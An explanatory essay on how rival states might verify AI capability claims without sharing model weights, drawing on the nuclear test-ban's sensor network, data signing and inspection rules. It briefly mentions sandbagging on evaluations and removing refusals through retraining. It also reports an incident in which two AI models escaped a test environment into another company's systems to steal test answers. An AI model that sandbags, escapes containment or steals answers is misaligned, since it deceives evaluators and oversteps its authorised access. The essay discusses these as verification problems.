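# Verifying rival states' AI capability claims without sharing model weights

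## What a capability claim is, and why the weights stay secret

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI model can or cannot do. Developers make such claims whenever they release a model, and customers soon find out how accurate they are. Rival states cannot check each other's claims as easily, at least for the models that matter most. Verifying a claim means getting evidence for it that does not depend on trusting whoever made it. The most direct evidence would be the model itself, which no state wants its rival to have.

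Suppose one state announces that its newest model cannot give serious help to anyone trying to build a biological weapon. To check this claim, a rival could ask for a copy of the model and spend a few months trying to get dangerous advice out of it, but the first state would refuse. Can the rival check the claim without a copy?

The state that makes the claim is the prover, and the state that checks it is the verifier. Both terms come from cryptography, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) uses them for agreements between governments about AI. The prover refuses to hand over the model's weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. A fairly short program combines these numbers with whatever the user types to produce the reply. An evaluation is a set of tasks that a tester gives a model to measure an ability. In the biological case, it might be a few hundred questions about growing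 and handling pathogens, with specialists marking the answers.

A verifier that relies on an evaluation can miss a violation by clearing a model that has the forbidden ability, or raise a false alarm by accusing a prover whose model lacks it. A missed violation leaves the verifier exposed to a danger it thinks it has ruled out, while a false alarm can wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping.

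With a fixed number of questions, reducing false alarms means missing more dangerous models, and vice versa. Suppose the two states agree that a model which would get 45% of such questions right in the long run is dangerous, and that one which would get 35% right is harmless. If the verifier asks 100 questions and objects to more than 40 correct answers, the harmless model will set off a false alarm by chance about one time in eight, and the dangerous one will pass nearly one time in five. If the verifier objects only to more than 45 correct answers, false alarms drop below 2%, but the dangerous model passes more than half the time. Asking more questions reduces both errors. With 1,000 independent questions and a threshold of 400, each falls below one in a thousand. These figures assume that the verifier is testing the right model and that the model is performing at its full ability, but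 a rival state can't take either for granted.

### Why handing over the weights hands over the model

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without having paid for its training or for the research and failed attempts that came before it. They don't need the developer's training data or methods, which the file doesn't give them. An inspector who leaves with a copy of the weights therefore has the model itself, whereas one who examines a warhead leaves without it, and the prover has no way to get the copy back.

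Sharing weights would lose a developer money, because it charges for access to a model that its competitors cannot run, and the price falls once they can. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A government that believes this is unlikely to sign a treaty that gives China the weights.

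The military loss may be larger. A model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in other people's software as well as its owner's. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals with further training, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. They can also search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, which would be very valuable to the opponent of any army that relied on it. According to Harack, states want secrecy because they fear that others will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies want it because they fear losing the insights that keep them ahead.

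This difficulty arises only with models whose weights a state or company withholds. Chinese developers publish the weights of many models, which anyone can download and test.

Outside testers of those models mostly get what Harack calls "black box" access. They can question the model and read its replies, but they can't see the weights, the training data or the algorithms. This protects the prover well, but it also lets the prover control everything the testers can't see, including which model is answering.

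In the opening case, the verifier also has to keep its test questions secret. Harack points out that a good test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain knowledge about them, so the verifier will not want to send the questions to a rival's laboratory. A prover who sees the questions in advance can also prepare the model for them, so that it passes while keeping the ability the test was meant to find.

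### Four kinds of claim

Statements about AI ability differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them, and it helps to separate four kinds.

A **floor claim** is a claim that a model can do at least a given thing. For example, a state might claim that its model can find an unknown security flaw in a widely used web browser. It can demonstrate this without sharing the weights. The verifier names the browser, and the model finds the flaw. Most of the difficulty is removed because the state wants the test to succeed, but it could still cheat, for instance by having a team of human experts supply the answers.

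A **ceiling claim** is a claim that a model cannot do more than a given thing. The statement about biological weapons is one. The prover wants the model to fail the test, but failure is much weaker evidence of inability than success is of ability. The model may have failed because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it badly, or because the model or its developer was sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below true ability.

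An **identity claim** is a claim that the model in use is the same one that was tested. For example, inspectors might examine a model in March, and in June the prover might tell them that its army's planning software now runs the same model. The inspectors can't rely on the product's name, since a developer can retrain a model and keep the name. Checking a few dozen ordinary replies may not be enough either, because two versions can behave alike on almost everything and differ on the one subject that worries the verifier.

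A **completeness claim** is a claim that no undeclared, stronger model exists. For example, a state might list four advanced models and say there is no fifth. Developers do hold back models stronger than those they sell, and one came to public notice through an accident in the summer of 2026. Two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. One was newly released. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the other was a more capable system, which OpenAI described as an internal research prototype never meant for release. Hugging Face had noticed and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. A government that vouches to a rival for every model inside its borders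 is making a large promise, given that a company can take days to learn what its own model has been doing. The United States government would also be vouching for models that private firms own.

The announcement in the opening case sounds like only a ceiling claim, but a rival who wants to feel safe also needs identity and completeness claims. Even a perfect test of the declared model would be little comfort if the prover's laboratories were using a different version or had a better one in another building. The rival can therefore rely on the ceiling claim only about as much as it can rely on the other two.

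### Why a state might shade the truth

States have lied about their weapons, both by exaggerating what they had and by hiding it. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, although the Soviet Union had only a handful that could reach the United States. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union denied having a very large biological weapons programme, which it ran after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

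The motives are much the same for AI. A state may overstate what its models can do in order to deter an attack, to win customers and allies for its technology, or to get a concession for giving up an ability it never had. It may understate their abilities to stay under a treaty limit, to avoid frightening its rival into a crash programme, or to preserve a method of attack that works only while the other side doesn't expect it.

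Companies have their own motive to understate their models' capabilities, because demonstrating them can now bring restrictions. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after American officials judged that it had similar capabilities. This doesn't show that either company understated its results. But a developer now takes a commercial risk when it shows a strong result to its own government, and a state would take a strategic risk by showing such a result to a rival.

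A state that overstates its capabilities makes false floor claims, which the verifier can answer by asking for a demonstration. False ceiling and completeness claims, which come from understatement, are harder to check, and an agreement to limit dangerous AI would depend on claims of these two kinds.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether each party can tell that the others comply. They think many agreements could be verified without speculative technology, and that with serious effort, rules on how data centres develop and run AI could become verifiable within a few years. But verifying how a state uses its computers would still leave much unknown about what the resulting model can do.

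Diplomats have not yet addressed either question. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI (the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI) and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House had not defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has the same two elements and no others. Each government chooses what to send through such a channel. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing reported it, the report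 could be very useful in a crisis, but Washington would be relying on Beijing's word rather than verifying the claim.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, came closest to the subject. He listed pre-release checks on advanced systems among the topics the American side expected to discuss in the next round of talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary did not include this item, and Bessent may only have meant that each country should check its own models. In a post that Stan quotes, Kratsios had written that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

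Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no way to check that either side does so. Trump later told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" and had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

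AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying the leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is a promise about conduct, not ability, so it falls outside the four kinds of claim. Bessent did not explain how either country would know if the other broke it.

People inside the industry have also pressed for something firmer. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools for controlling the pace of AI development as AI systems do more of it themselves. Their reason, in the passage thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab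 Employee Open Letter*, was that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Verification is an obvious candidate for such a tool, and experts in Nolan's article raise it, some using nuclear arms control as the model. The signatories' published request does not use the word "verification", and they had no power to commit the government they were asking to act.

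Neither the US nor the Chinese government has committed to verifying the other's claims about AI or to letting its own be checked. A joint US-Chinese paper on verification appeared in November 2026, but it binds neither government.

### The test-ban precedent

Rival states have already built a verification system that doesn't require them to show each other their bomb designs. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, including those that a state calls peaceful. It is still not in force because 44 states named in an annex must all ratify it first. The United States and China signed in 1996 but have never ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission in Vienna, funded by the signatory states, nevertheless operates a worldwide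 network of sensors and shares the data with all of them, so the United States and China already take part in checking each other's compliance. No state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, but the sensors detect the effects of an explosion from far away and reveal little about the bomb's design.

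## How the test ban's shared sensors work

A Vienna commission known as the CTBTO runs the test ban's sensor network, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The sensors can detect nuclear explosions underground, underwater and in the air, but a state testing in secret would most likely do so underground, according to Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*. An explosion in the air or the sea would spread radioactive material that many stations could detect. Every nuclear explosion since 1980 has been underground.

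### From the blast to a location

An underground explosion squeezes the rock around it, and the squeeze travels outwards as seismic waves. CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring* describes the main kinds. P-waves arrive first. They push and pull the ground along their direction of travel, as sound does in air, and pass through the Earth's deep interior. S-waves shake the ground from side to side and travel a little over half as fast. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface and arrive last. The nearest station may register the event within seconds, and distant ones within about ten minutes.

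At each station, a seismometer turns the movement of the ground into a voltage. A recorder samples the voltage, usually at least 40 times a second, using a clock accurate to a hundredth of a second. Modern seismometers can register movements as small as the spacing between atoms in a crystal. But wind, ocean waves and traffic keep the ground moving, so engineers prefer to build stations on hard rock in remote places.

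Many stations also use an array, a set of nine to 25 seismometers spread over several kilometres or more. A wave from a distant explosion reaches one side of the array before the other. Analysts shift the recordings so that the wave lines up, then add them, which strengthens the wave while the random noise partly cancels. With 25 sensors and independent noise at each, the signal-to-noise ratio is five times that of a single sensor. Analysts also use the delays across the array to work out the direction the wave came from.

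The gap between the arrival of the P-waves and the S-waves gives the distance to the source. If P-waves travel along a path at 8 kilometres a second and S-waves at 4.5, the gap grows by about one second for every ten kilometres, so a gap of 90 seconds puts the source about 930 kilometres away. Explosions make fairly weak S-waves, though, because they push outwards in every direction at once. For distant explosions, the location depends mainly on when the P-waves reached many stations.

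That calculation has four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and the time of the explosion. A computer starts with a rough guess at all four and works out when the P-waves should have reached each station. It compares these times with the recorded ones, adjusts the guess to reduce the sum of the squared differences, and repeats this until the guess barely changes. Four arrival times are enough in principle, and extra ones show how far off the answer might be. An error of one second in an arrival time can shift the estimated location by eight kilometres or more. Clock errors are much smaller than a second, so most of the error comes from differences in how fast rocks carry the waves.

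The IMS has two seismic networks. The 50 primary stations continuously send their recordings to the International Data Centre (IDC), the office in Vienna that gathers and analyses the data for all member states. The 120 auxiliary stations send theirs on request. Coyne and colleagues explain that when the primary stations detect an event, the IDC requests recordings from the auxiliary stations within 30 degrees of it (about 3,300 kilometres) and from any others that probably recorded it.

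### What the other sensors add

Sound can cross thousands of kilometres of deep ocean with little loss. Water gets colder with depth, which slows sound, but the pressure also rises, which speeds it up. Sound travels slowest in the layer where these effects balance, and sound leaving this layer bends back into it. Six of the 11 hydroacoustic stations hang underwater microphones, or hydrophones, in this layer, in triangles about two kilometres across, so that differences in arrival time give the direction. The other five stations are cheaper and less effective. They use seismometers on steep-sided islands, where sound in the water turns into seismic waves in the rock.

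Infrasound stations monitor the atmosphere by measuring tiny changes in air pressure at 0.02 to 4 cycles a second, far below the range of human hearing. Wind is the main source of interference, so engineers connect each sensor to pipes that take in air at several points, which averages out the gusts.

All of these instruments record waves, which can't show that an explosion was nuclear because a large chemical explosion also shakes the ground and the air. Radioactive material can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, because many of the substances a nuclear explosion produces come only from splitting atoms.

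A radionuclide station pumps at least 12,000 cubic metres of air a day through a filter. The filter then sits for up to a day while much of the natural radioactivity dies away, and a detector measures its gamma rays for about 20 hours. Each radioactive substance gives off gamma rays of characteristic energies. Coyne and colleagues count 84 substances as relevant to the treaty, and the proportions of these substances help analysts tell a bomb from a nuclear power plant or a reprocessing plant.

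An underground explosion may trap nearly all of its radioactive particles, so 40 of the 80 radionuclide stations will also measure xenon, a gas that barely reacts with anything. It can seep out through cracks in the rock, and rain doesn't wash it out of the air. The stations measure four radioactive forms of xenon. A bomb makes them all in an instant, whereas a reactor builds up the long-lived forms over months, so fresh xenon from a bomb contains a different mix of forms than fresh xenon from a reactor. But the amount of one form, xenon-135, halves every nine hours and is practically gone after a week. What remains can resemble the xenon that reactors and medical isotope factories release all the time.

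The gas from an underground test may also never escape. After North Korea's test in May 2009, the network located the explosion but found no radioactive xenon from it. Only radionuclides can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but failing to find them doesn't rule this out.

### How much of the network exists

The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories that re-examine samples from the radionuclide stations, for a total of 337 facilities, according to CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*. The numbers certified by the end of 2025 come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

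| Facility | What it measures | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion, continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion, on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and xenon at 40 stations | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Samples from radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |
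| Total | | 337 | 307 |

A certificate shows that a station met the requirements when the CTBTO checked it, but the station may have broken down since. When the CTBTO certified the last hydroacoustic station in June 2017, it announced that this part of the network was complete. But half of another station, off Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, had sent no data since March 2014, when its cable broke on the sea floor 189 kilometres from shore. The CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* describes how a cable ship pulled up the two ends and spliced in a new length. The hydrophones, which had been without power for 12 years, began sending data again on 17 June 2026. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were then fully operational, which none of the other three technologies had achieved.

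Much of the remaining equipment is ageing. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025, according to the annual report, and the member states have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms.

### Trusting a station on a rival's soil

The state that hosts a station normally owns and operates it, under the authority of the organisation's technical secretariat (Article IV of the treaty; CTBTO, 2023). Eighty-nine states host stations. The United States relies on a station run by China for data on ground motion at Lanzhou, and China relies on 38 certified facilities run by the United States (CTBTO, *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station*). In the spring of 2025, less than two years after Russia withdrew its ratification, the CTBTO was still training Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow.

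A host with something to hide could alter a recording, or send an old one from a quiet day. It could also interfere with the sensor or unplug it.

As part of the protection, every station of a given type has to meet the same minimum standards for sensitivity, timing and calibration, whoever hosts it. The CTBTO checks a station before certifying it, and again after any equipment change that significantly affects its data. Every member state also has a right to all the data, so a host can compare its own recordings with those from every other station.

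Forgery is a separate problem. By 1988, years before the treaty, Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, had spent nearly two decades on it. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a scheme in which every party can read all the data, and no one can forge any undetected unless all the parties collude. Being able to read the data matters to the host, which would otherwise have to wonder what else an instrument on its territory was sending out.

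For a treaty with many members, another Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures, in which a private key makes a signature and the matching public key can only check it. Washington, Beijing and Vienna can therefore all check a recording from Lanzhou without being able to forge one. If they shared a single secret key instead, anyone who could check a recording could also forge one, and a state accused of testing could say that its accuser had done so.

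The signatures are only as good as the handling of the keys. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties*, describe how one international monitoring body handled them. They don't name it, but their description fits the IMS. Together with the technical account by Coyne and colleagues, it gives this sequence:

1. A team at the station generates the pair of keys. The private key stays inside a tamper-resistant device, which reports any attempt to get at it.
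2. Observers at the station send the public key to a key management centre, in messages that carry their own digital signatures.
3. Officers at the centre check those signatures. A minimum number of them must agree before the centre issues a certificate, which states that this public key belongs to this station. Nobody can approve one alone.
4. The station cuts its recordings into short frames, of ten seconds or less for most seismic data. It computes a fingerprint of the data from each sensor, which changes if anyone alters a single digit, and signs the fingerprint with the private key. In the newer data format it also numbers each frame and signs the whole of it.
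5. Along with the measurements, the station reports whether its clock is right, whether someone is running a calibration, and whether the door of the equipment vault is open.
6. The frames go to Vienna by satellite, cable or other links. The IDC checks each signature with the public key, and so can any member state that receives the data.

The CTBTO still works this way. In April 2026 it ran a course for station staff on generating keys and installing certificates, according to its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

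An altered recording fails the check because its fingerprint no longer matches. An old recording has a valid signature, but Crawford and Chadwick say that the data include information that exposes a replay. If someone cuts the line, the IDC can see that the data have stopped. Stations that transmit continuously have to deliver at least 98% of their data, and 97% within five minutes. They also store at least a week's worth so they can fill the gap after a genuine breakdown.

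But ordinary outages are common enough that a host state might be able to pass off a deliberate one as routine. The communications network was available 96.6% of the time in 2025, against a target of 99.5%, and the CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites.

A signature also can't show that the sensor was measuring the real ground. A host that got between the sensor and the signing device could feed in a false signal, which the device would sign. Designers try to sign the data as close to the sensor as possible, but Crawford and Chadwick report that this was sometimes impractical, for example with instruments deep underground or on the sea floor. There the system depends more on vault alarms and other stations. Crawford and Chadwick conclude that signatures add to the trust that comes from involving many stations and many people, but could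 not create it alone.

Overlap between stations therefore provides much of the protection against false data. Seismic waves that reach a station in China also reach stations in Kazakhstan, Japan and Australia, so a false quiet recording would not match theirs. Different types of sensor also overlap. *Putting the CTBT into practice* gives the example of the Arctic and the Mediterranean, where hydroacoustic coverage is thin but seismic stations pick up waves that pass from the sea into the land.

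An accident in Russia tested this in August 2019. An explosion near Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. About two days later the radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting, and Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August, according to The Independent. A fifth station, Peledui, also went offline. A CTBTO simulation showed the plume reaching Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo between 10 and 13 August. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who worked closely with the CTBTO, told the German broadcaster DW that the pattern could indicate a deliberate switch-off. Bilibino fits that theory less well, because it lies in the far east, outside the area the simulation covered.

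Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, argued in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. This is convincing for seismic waves but less so for radioactive gas, which goes only where the wind takes it. DW described a model in which the plume stayed almost entirely over Russian territory. In that case, foreign stations would have been a poor substitute for the missing Russian ones. People outside Russia noticed within days that the stations had stopped sending data. Peledui and Bilibino, the two stations farthest from the accident, soon came back online, and Lassina Zerbo, then the head of the CTBTO, said they were sending the data from the period they had been offline.

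### Why distant sensors are enough

The design depends on the signal leaving the country by itself. A state can weaken the waves from an explosion, for instance by setting it off in a large cavity, but it can't stop them from crossing the border. An AI model sends out no comparable signal. An outsider might measure the power a data centre draws and the heat it gives off, but a model that can help design a pathogen may need no more power and produce no more heat than one that can't.

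The signal from a nuclear test travels beyond the test site, so the sensor doesn't have to be inside it. The treaty lists the stations and their locations, so a host can keep its secrets away from them. Testing an AI model, however, requires querying the model itself, on a computer that the prover would rather not let outsiders access.

The signal also reveals little about the weapon. Seismologists can estimate the size of the explosion, though the estimate depends on the local rock and groundwater. They can't work out the bomb's shape or its electronics. Radioactive debris can reveal more. American scientists learned a good deal about early Soviet bombs from particles that aircraft collected in the 1940s and 1950s. But when a test is underground, most of the debris stays in the ground.

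Most inspection equipment has to satisfy two parties. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, point out that when an instrument measures a rival's nuclear material, the host must be sure that it gives away no secrets, and the monitor must be sure that its readings are true. A test-ban seismometer hundreds of kilometres from the test site gives the host little to worry about, so the engineers could concentrate on making its readings trustworthy to the monitor. An instrument that examined an AI model directly would have to satisfy both parties.

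The IMS also has an easier task, because the treaty bans explosions, which sensors can record. A stored warhead makes no seismic waves, so the network can't count such warheads or tell whether they would work. A ceiling claim about an AI model is closer to a claim about a stored warhead, because it concerns what the model could do if asked.

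## The common data centre, national judgement and inspection

The test-ban network picks up any strong enough disturbance, whatever its cause. On a typical day the IDC in Vienna registers more than a hundred seismic events, most of them earthquakes. Its computers and analysts work out when and where each one happened and set aside those that look natural. Governments then decide for themselves whether any of the others was a nuclear test.

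### From raw signals to a reviewed bulletin

More than 30 gigabytes of data a day travel from the stations to the IDC and from the IDC to member states, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Software first examines each station's recordings separately. It filters out the noisiest frequencies and compares the signal's average strength over the last second or so with its average over the last minute. When the recent average rises far enough above the longer one, the software records a detection, with its time, strength and, where possible, direction. Setting the required difference lower catches weaker explosions, but also more lorries and gusts of wind.

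It is harder to work out which detections at different stations came from the same event. The software tries out possible places and times for the event. An earthquake in northern Chile at noon, for example, should send P-waves to a station 2,700 kilometres away by about 12:05 and to one 5,500 kilometres away by about 12:09. If several stations recorded a wave at roughly the predicted times, the software groups those detections into one event and calculates its location. When two earthquakes happen a few minutes apart, the software may combine some detections from each into a third event that never happened.

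Member states get a first automatic list about an hour after an event, using the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. A second list, at four hours, adds the auxiliary seismic stations and infrasound, and a third, at six hours, adds any data that has arrived since. Analysts then review the results by hand, correcting arrival times, removing false events and looking for real ones that the software missed. Within two days of the event, the IDC sends member states the resulting Reviewed Event Bulletin.

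Radioactive material takes longer, because the wind may take days or weeks to carry it to a station. Once it arrives, sampling, measurement and automatic processing take at least two more days. To find where the particles on a filter came from, analysts use weather records to trace the air backwards from the station and check whether its path crosses the place and time of a seismic event.

### Telling earthquakes from explosions

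The IDC next applies a set of screening tests to the reviewed events. The simplest test is depth, because nobody can place a bomb much more than ten kilometres underground, so a deeper event must be natural. Analysts can measure the depth from an echo, which is the part of the wave that travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and follows the direct wave to the station. For a source 30 kilometres down, the echo arrives about nine seconds after the direct wave. When the source is very shallow, the echo merges with the direct wave, and many earthquakes are shallow enough to need another test.

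The best-known test for telling an explosion from an earthquake compares two measures of size. Body-wave magnitude comes from P-waves that vibrate about once a second, and surface-wave magnitude comes from slow waves that take about 20 seconds to rise and fall. Both scales are logarithmic, so one extra unit means a wave ten times as large. An earthquake produces more of the slow waves because rock slips along a large fault, while an explosion starts in a small space and is over in a fraction of a second. If both have a body-wave magnitude of 5, the earthquake's surface-wave magnitude may be near 5 and the explosion's near 4. The gap is sometimes smaller. North Korea's tests in 2006 and 2009 made stronger surface waves than expected, and some seismologists argued for a more cautious version of the rule. The test can't be used for very small events, because their surface waves are lost in the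 background noise.

Seismologists can instead compare P-waves with S-waves at stations within one or two thousand kilometres. Explosions make relatively weak S-waves, especially at high frequencies. But some rocks absorb S-waves more than others, so seismologists have to adjust this test for each region, using earlier earthquakes and explosions there.

The first movement of the ground can also help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every station should first move up. An earthquake pushes the rock in some directions and pulls it in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down. A clear downward first movement at even one station is good evidence against an explosion, but only a fairly strong event produces a first movement that stands out from the noise.

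Explosions in water produce a distinctive series of regular pulses on hydrophones, because the bubble of hot gas swells and collapses several times. Mining blasts often show a pattern too, because engineers fire the charges in rows a fraction of a second apart. If the delay is a fifth of a second, the waves reinforce each other at 5, 10 and 15 cycles a second. This pattern suggests a mine, although a state might try to hide a nuclear test among the blasts.

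The IDC reports numerically how well each event meets the screening criteria. It sets aside events that look natural or like ordinary industrial activity, but it doesn't label the rest as nuclear. An event may stay on the list only because the stations recorded it too faintly for screening to work. Keeping such events gives governments more to review, but it lowers the chance that a real nuclear test is screened out as an earthquake. A state trying to hide a nuclear test would aim to keep the event small, so verifiers most need screening for the small events where it helps least.

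### Who decides what an event was

The IDC's reports leave the "final judgements" about any event to the member states, under the treaty text that the CTBTO publishes. Every state has a right to all the data, raw and processed. Without charge, a state can ask for the IDC's analysis methods, have the centre install the state's own software, or set its own screening criteria for the centre to apply automatically. It can also ask the IDC's experts to help identify a particular event, but every other member can see the result. For countries with few seismologists, the CTBTO provides training and a free software package called "NDC in a box" for the national data centre (NDC), the office in each country that receives and studies the data.

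A government can combine the shared data with intelligence from its national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and other sources) without disclosing that intelligence to the treaty organisation in Vienna. The treaty permits the use of these sources, within international law, and forbids other members to interfere with them. The government may then reach a conclusion that the IDC has not, as the United States did when it accused China of a secret test at Lop Nor.

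This division of labour makes it easier for rivals to join the same system, since no government has to agree in advance to accept foreign officials' verdict. The IDC's staff can report an awkward measurement without accusing anyone. A country with no spy satellites gets the same recordings as the United States, and if a large power misrepresents them, scientists elsewhere can point this out.

Leaving judgement to each state means that nobody at the data centre in Vienna can settle a dispute. A government that wants to disbelieve an accusation can always find some reason for doubt in the data. When the accuser relies on secret intelligence, other states have to trust it or judge without it, which shared monitoring was meant to avoid. Countries without their own experts will probably follow an ally's interpretation, even though they have every recording.

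Two governments could divide the work of testing AI models in a similar way. A joint centre would run agreed evaluations and report the scores, and each government would decide whether the model was dangerous. Sharing the raw data would be harder, though, because a full record of a biological weapons test would contain the verifier's secret questions and possibly some dangerous answers.

### From a question to an inspection

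Many suspicious events have an ordinary explanation. To head off some questions, the treaty asks states to voluntarily report any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, in advance if possible. States should first try to resolve doubts among themselves, and a state that receives a direct question has 48 hours to answer. The state asking can instead go through the Executive Council, the treaty's governing committee, and can call for a Council meeting if the answers don't satisfy it. It can also request an inspection without taking any of these steps first.

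The main purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place. A request for an inspection may use data from the shared network, technical information from a state's own sources, or both. It has to give the estimated time and place of the event, with margins of error, and all the data behind the suspicion. A government whose best evidence comes from a secret satellite therefore has to choose between keeping the satellite secret and using the evidence.

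The suspected state hears of the request within six hours and has up to 72 hours to explain itself. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and at least 30 members have to vote in favour. The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) sets the Council's membership at 51 states from six regions. An inspection needs slightly less support than most important decisions, which require two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection by staying away. The three largest regional groups have 29 seats between them, so the accuser needs support from at least four regions.

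A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the preparations, and it can temporarily lose its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. These penalties protect states from harassment, but they may also discourage a government whose evidence is suggestive but incomplete.

If the Council agrees, the inspectors must arrive in the country within six days of the request and start work within another three. The team may have no more than 40 people in the country, except during drilling, and none may come from the accusing or accused state. The accuser can propose an observer. The host may refuse, but the inspection report will record the refusal.

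The search area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres or stretch more than 50 kilometres in any direction. According to an article-by-article analysis of the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), this rules out inspecting several separate places at once, or a strip one kilometre wide and a thousand long. A circle of 1,000 square kilometres has a radius of about 18 kilometres, so the estimated location must be accurate to within roughly that distance, or inspectors may search the wrong place.

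For up to 25 days after the vote, the team can fly over the area, look for disturbed ground, measure radiation, take samples and listen for aftershocks, the small tremors caused by rock settling around the cavity left by an explosion. It then reports to the Council. Starting an inspection requires a vote in favour, but it then continues unless a majority of all the Council's members, at least 26, votes to stop it. In the second stage, the team may also use radar, magnetic measurements and artificial seismic waves to look for a cavity or rubble underground. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote. The whole inspection can last 60 days, or 130 with an extension.

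The team reports what it found and how far the host cooperated. The report goes to all the member states, and the Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. Even at this stage, governments make the judgement rather than the inspectors. The members can suspend a violator's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations, where five nuclear powers have a veto in the Security Council.

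### What the host may hide

A military test site may hold many secrets that have nothing to do with a suspected explosion. Managed access is the set of rules that lets the host protect them during an inspection. The host can cover equipment, keep photographs of sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection and provide its own camera operator. Inspectors may not seek or record information that is clearly unrelated to their task.

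The host can also limit what an instrument reveals, because a full gamma-ray measurement might give away information about nuclear material stored nearby. The treaty allows the host to restrict a measurement to showing whether the relevant kinds of radiation are present, and to restrict the analysis of samples in the same way. An instrument that tested a secret AI model would need a similar restriction, perhaps reporting only whether the model's score passed an agreed limit.

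The host can close some places to the inspectors, at least at first. It may declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, which is 5% of the largest possible search area. The inspectors can put equipment right up to the boundary of a site and look in from there. If they show that they need to go inside, the host is supposed to let a few of them in on negotiated terms. Ordinary buildings are off limits until the second stage, and entering them then requires a similar justification.

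The host has the final say on access, so a guilty state could keep inspectors away from the one place that matters. But it must offer some other way of answering their question, and it may not use the access rules to hide a violation. The inspection report will also record what it refused. Closing four square kilometres may not be enough to hide an explosion, which tends to leave evidence over a wider area, such as aftershocks or gas seeping through cracks. A refusal can't prove guilt, though, since an innocent state may have real secrets in the same place.

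These rules would be much weaker for AI because the host may have more than eight days between learning of the request and the start of the inspection. That is too little time to fill in a deep cavity and remove all the radioactive gas, but a developer could move or delete a secret model's weights in an afternoon.

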